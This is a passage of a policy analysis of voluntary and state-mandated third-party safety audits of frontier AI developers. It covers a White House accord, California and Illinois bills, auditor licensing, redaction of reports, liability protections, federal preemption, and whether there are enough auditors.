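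The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They then promised that each would have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By that date they will also announce a plan for controls that keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date.

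Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The published deadlines also do not specify what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read the result, or what would count as failing. A contract for either two weeks of testing or a year inside the company with full access would satisfy the wording.

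The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards. An auditor could use that month to criticise a weak draft, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work.

The deadlines don't specify an auditor for any of the six companies. Anthropic has already announced arrangements for METR and Accenture to work inside the company, and could presumably count one of them as its auditor. The other five companies have four weeks from the meeting to choose an auditor, less time than METR and OpenAI needed to investigate a single incident.

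### Bills that are not yet law

Proposals that would go further include the federal FRONTIER Act and California's Assure Act, neither of which is binding yet. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which it was circulating in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

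The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A court test protects developers from an official who blocks a model for political reasons, which is a real danger when the White House is drawing AI testers closer to itself. But "imminent" is very hard to prove about a model nobody has released. Most of the evidence would have to come from the developer, so the government's case would depend on how much the evaluators had seen and could pass on. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

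### Licensed or unlicensed auditors

If auditors need a licence to work, the state can discipline them by revoking it. Without licensing, an auditor that gives its clients undeserved praise can lose its reputation among experts and still find work with developers who want favourable audits. The chief executive of the Transparency Coalition told California legislators that registered auditors could give people the kind of confidence in AI systems that audited accounts give them in businesses, according to Citizen Portal, which reports on public meetings.

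At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature. Its witness argued that there are no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, so a register would encourage audits of questionable quality and create distrust. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a software industry group, also opposed the bill. Industry groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but the Chamber's argument is a good one against *licensing*. A state that can't tell a good audit from a bad one will probably test for what it can measure, such as insurance, paperwork and accounting certificates. It might then reject small firms that have examined frontier models while licensing large firms that never have.

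The argument is weaker against a register of auditors. A state doesn't need a theory of good auditing to record who the auditors are, who pays them and who has complained about them, or to remove one that lied about its qualifications. California will have had a year to use its criteria for expert auditors before registration becomes compulsory, which seems the right order. Customers may, however, take "registered with the State of California" to mean "approved". SB 813 requires the agency to state that its criteria don't endorse any AI system, but that notice will be on the agency's website, and customers who read only an auditor's brochure won't see it.

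### The company's promises or an outside standard

Illinois will mostly check developers against frameworks they write themselves. The best reason is that nobody knows enough yet to write the rules. Ziosi says that acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Letting developers choose their methods and disclose the results produces evidence for better rules later. The Center for Democracy and Technology says experts don't agree on which risks matter most or how they might arise, so an official standard could easily focus on the wrong ones.

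Auditing developers against their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. In Illinois, a company can be fined for breaking its framework, but not for keeping to a weaker one. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for 20 days before staff use it, and misses the target once. Another promises to test "as appropriate" and does almost nothing. The first gets the worse audit and perhaps a fine, so its lawyers will have reason to recommend a vaguer promise at the next yearly revision. The developer has to publish a justification for any material change, so outsiders will at least be able to see the promise weaken.

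An earlier version of SB 813 offered a compromise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it covered two kinds of audit, one for compliance with state law and another against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators dropped the second kind, but the idea of two tiers is sound. A state could set a low minimum standard covering well-understood practices, such as keeping complete logs, running the filters on every route and testing before wide internal use. Auditors would check every company against that standard and against any further commitments it had made. If a company broke one of those further commitments, the finding would be published but the company would not be fined, so that the risk of a fine would not discourage ambitious commitments.

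### Who gets to read the report

Publishing an audit report lets outsiders find the auditor's mistakes, but it can also reveal details that would help thieves or competitors. Staff may also speak more freely if the auditor's notes won't be published. Under the EU's code, which leans towards confidentiality, developers send the AI Office a full report on each model and publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

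Illinois seems to have a public system, but oddly, its audit provisions do not require developers to give the state an unredacted report. The developer publishes a redacted report and sends the state a copy of that version. If the state emergency agency or the attorney general asks to see the report, the developer may still apply the same redactions. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters must have thought the state might obtain one.

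The official who decides whether to fine a company may therefore see only what the company publishes on its website. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, but nobody outside the company and its auditor can check whether the justification is honest. Giving the state full reports and the public redacted ones would combine the advantages of both systems, and Illinois could do this by amending a couple of sentences.

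### Liability and safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a legal protection that a company earns by doing something lawmakers want to encourage. The drafts collected on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of the bill contained one. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

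Supporters of legal protection for audited developers could fairly say that a voluntary audit is otherwise a bad deal for the developer. It costs money, takes up staff time, and creates a document that an injured customer's lawyer can quote in court. Legal protection might persuade companies that would never agree to an audit out of goodwill.

Yet a certificate would give developers the same protection whichever certifier granted it, so they would look for the most lenient one. The injured person, who has seen none of the logs, would then have to overcome the certificate. It would also be too early to give audits so much weight, because good teams still miss faults that researchers have planted for them to find.

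Under the final law, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can give the audit a lot of weight or very little, depending on how thorough it was. This leaves developers with less certainty but gives them a reason to pay for a good audit, because a weak one might be discredited under cross-examination. The state could reconsider a stronger protection for certifiers that had shown how often they catch faults planted in tests.

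### Federal override of state law

Developers train one model for the whole country, and the harms that state AI laws address would cross state borders. Levi and colleagues describe these laws as an emerging patchwork. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Only the federal government has the classified information needed to judge some claims about weapons. If all fifty states required their own audits, the same few experts would spend their time repeating the same report for each state.

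That argument makes a strong case for a federal audit law, but a much weaker one for overriding state laws now, while the federal alternative is an accord with no penalties. Overriding them would replace developers' duty to be audited with a promise to hire an auditor. State laws also produce evidence that Congress can use, as Ziosi argues about California's law.

Illinois law has a clause that could reduce the patchwork of state audit rules. The state can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires audits at least roughly equivalent to its own and meets similar tests on incident reports and catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal rules instead, and a breach of those rules becomes a breach of Illinois law. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it requires nothing. If other states copied the clause, developers could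 have one audit for all of them without Congress having to abolish state laws.

### Whether there are enough auditors

If ten developers each need a yearly company audit that takes ten people four months, the audits require 400 person-months of work, or about 33 full-time people. If each developer also releases four substantially new models a year, and five outsiders test each model for a month, the testing requires about 17 more people. There are a few hundred full-time evaluators outside the developers. If there are 300, the audits and testing together would occupy 50 of them, or a sixth.

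There are probably enough people for audits of moderate depth, though the team sizes are guesses and these people already have other work. Deeper audits would be harder to staff, since keeping ten people permanently inside each of ten developers would take a third of the field.

The totals also don't show shortages in particular subjects, because an expert in deceptive behaviour can't replace one in pathogens. Conflicts of interest will rule out some qualified experts. Meanwhile, all six signatories of the accord are looking for an auditor in the same month.

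Illinois's definition of competence increases the supply of eligible auditors. It requires an auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. This could work well if the specialists join early enough to help decide what to test.

The delay until 2028 gives Illinois and the developers about a year to prepare. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies run a trial audit before the law requires one. Trials would also let new auditors practice under experienced ones while mistakes would not harm the client.
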